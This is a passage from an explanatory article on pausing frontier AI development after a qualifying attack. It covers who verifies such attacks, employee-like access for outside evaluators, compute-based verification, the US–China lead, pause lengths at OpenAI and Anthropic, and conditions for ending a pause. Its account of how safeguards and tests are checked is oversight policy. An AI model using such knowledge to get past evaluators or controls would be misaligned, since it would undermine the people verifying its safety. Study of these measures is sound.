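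The developer cannot be the only judge of whether an attack qualifies, since it would bear much of the burden of a pause. But it holds the records of what its model did, so a verifier needs access to them. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, what Amodei calls "employee-like access". Evaluators with this access could compare the company's records with a victim's without publishing either. They would need to report to the whole group and be protected from dismissal by the company they were checking.

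Somebody must also verify that a company has paused. The suspicion that Anthropic's delay was part of its normal cycle shows how hard this is from outside. Lifland prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over setting rules based on capability thresholds. Inspectors could measure computing use more directly than a model's danger, although companies might dispute which work counts as research.

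The number of participants a pause needs depends on how long it lasts. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause would use up roughly 12 to 23% of that lead, so the American companies could probably pause occasionally without China. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown will be needed to make the risk very small, and that would require an international agreement. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Either government could use a hotline to report a qualifying attack, but the two would still have to agree on how to respond.

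In 2026, OpenAI fixed its reinforcement learning pause at two weeks. Anthropic set a minimum of six weeks for its pretraining delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. That summer, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

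Ending the pause on a fixed date is easy to enforce, but the date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem. A requirement to prove that the model is safe might never be met, because evidence can stay inconclusive for years. The group could instead require that the new safeguards stop the original attack and a set of variations chosen by outside testers, and that the developer's revised tests detect the ability the earlier ones missed. If a company had not met these conditions after, say, 90 days, the pause would end unless the verifier published its reasons for extending it.
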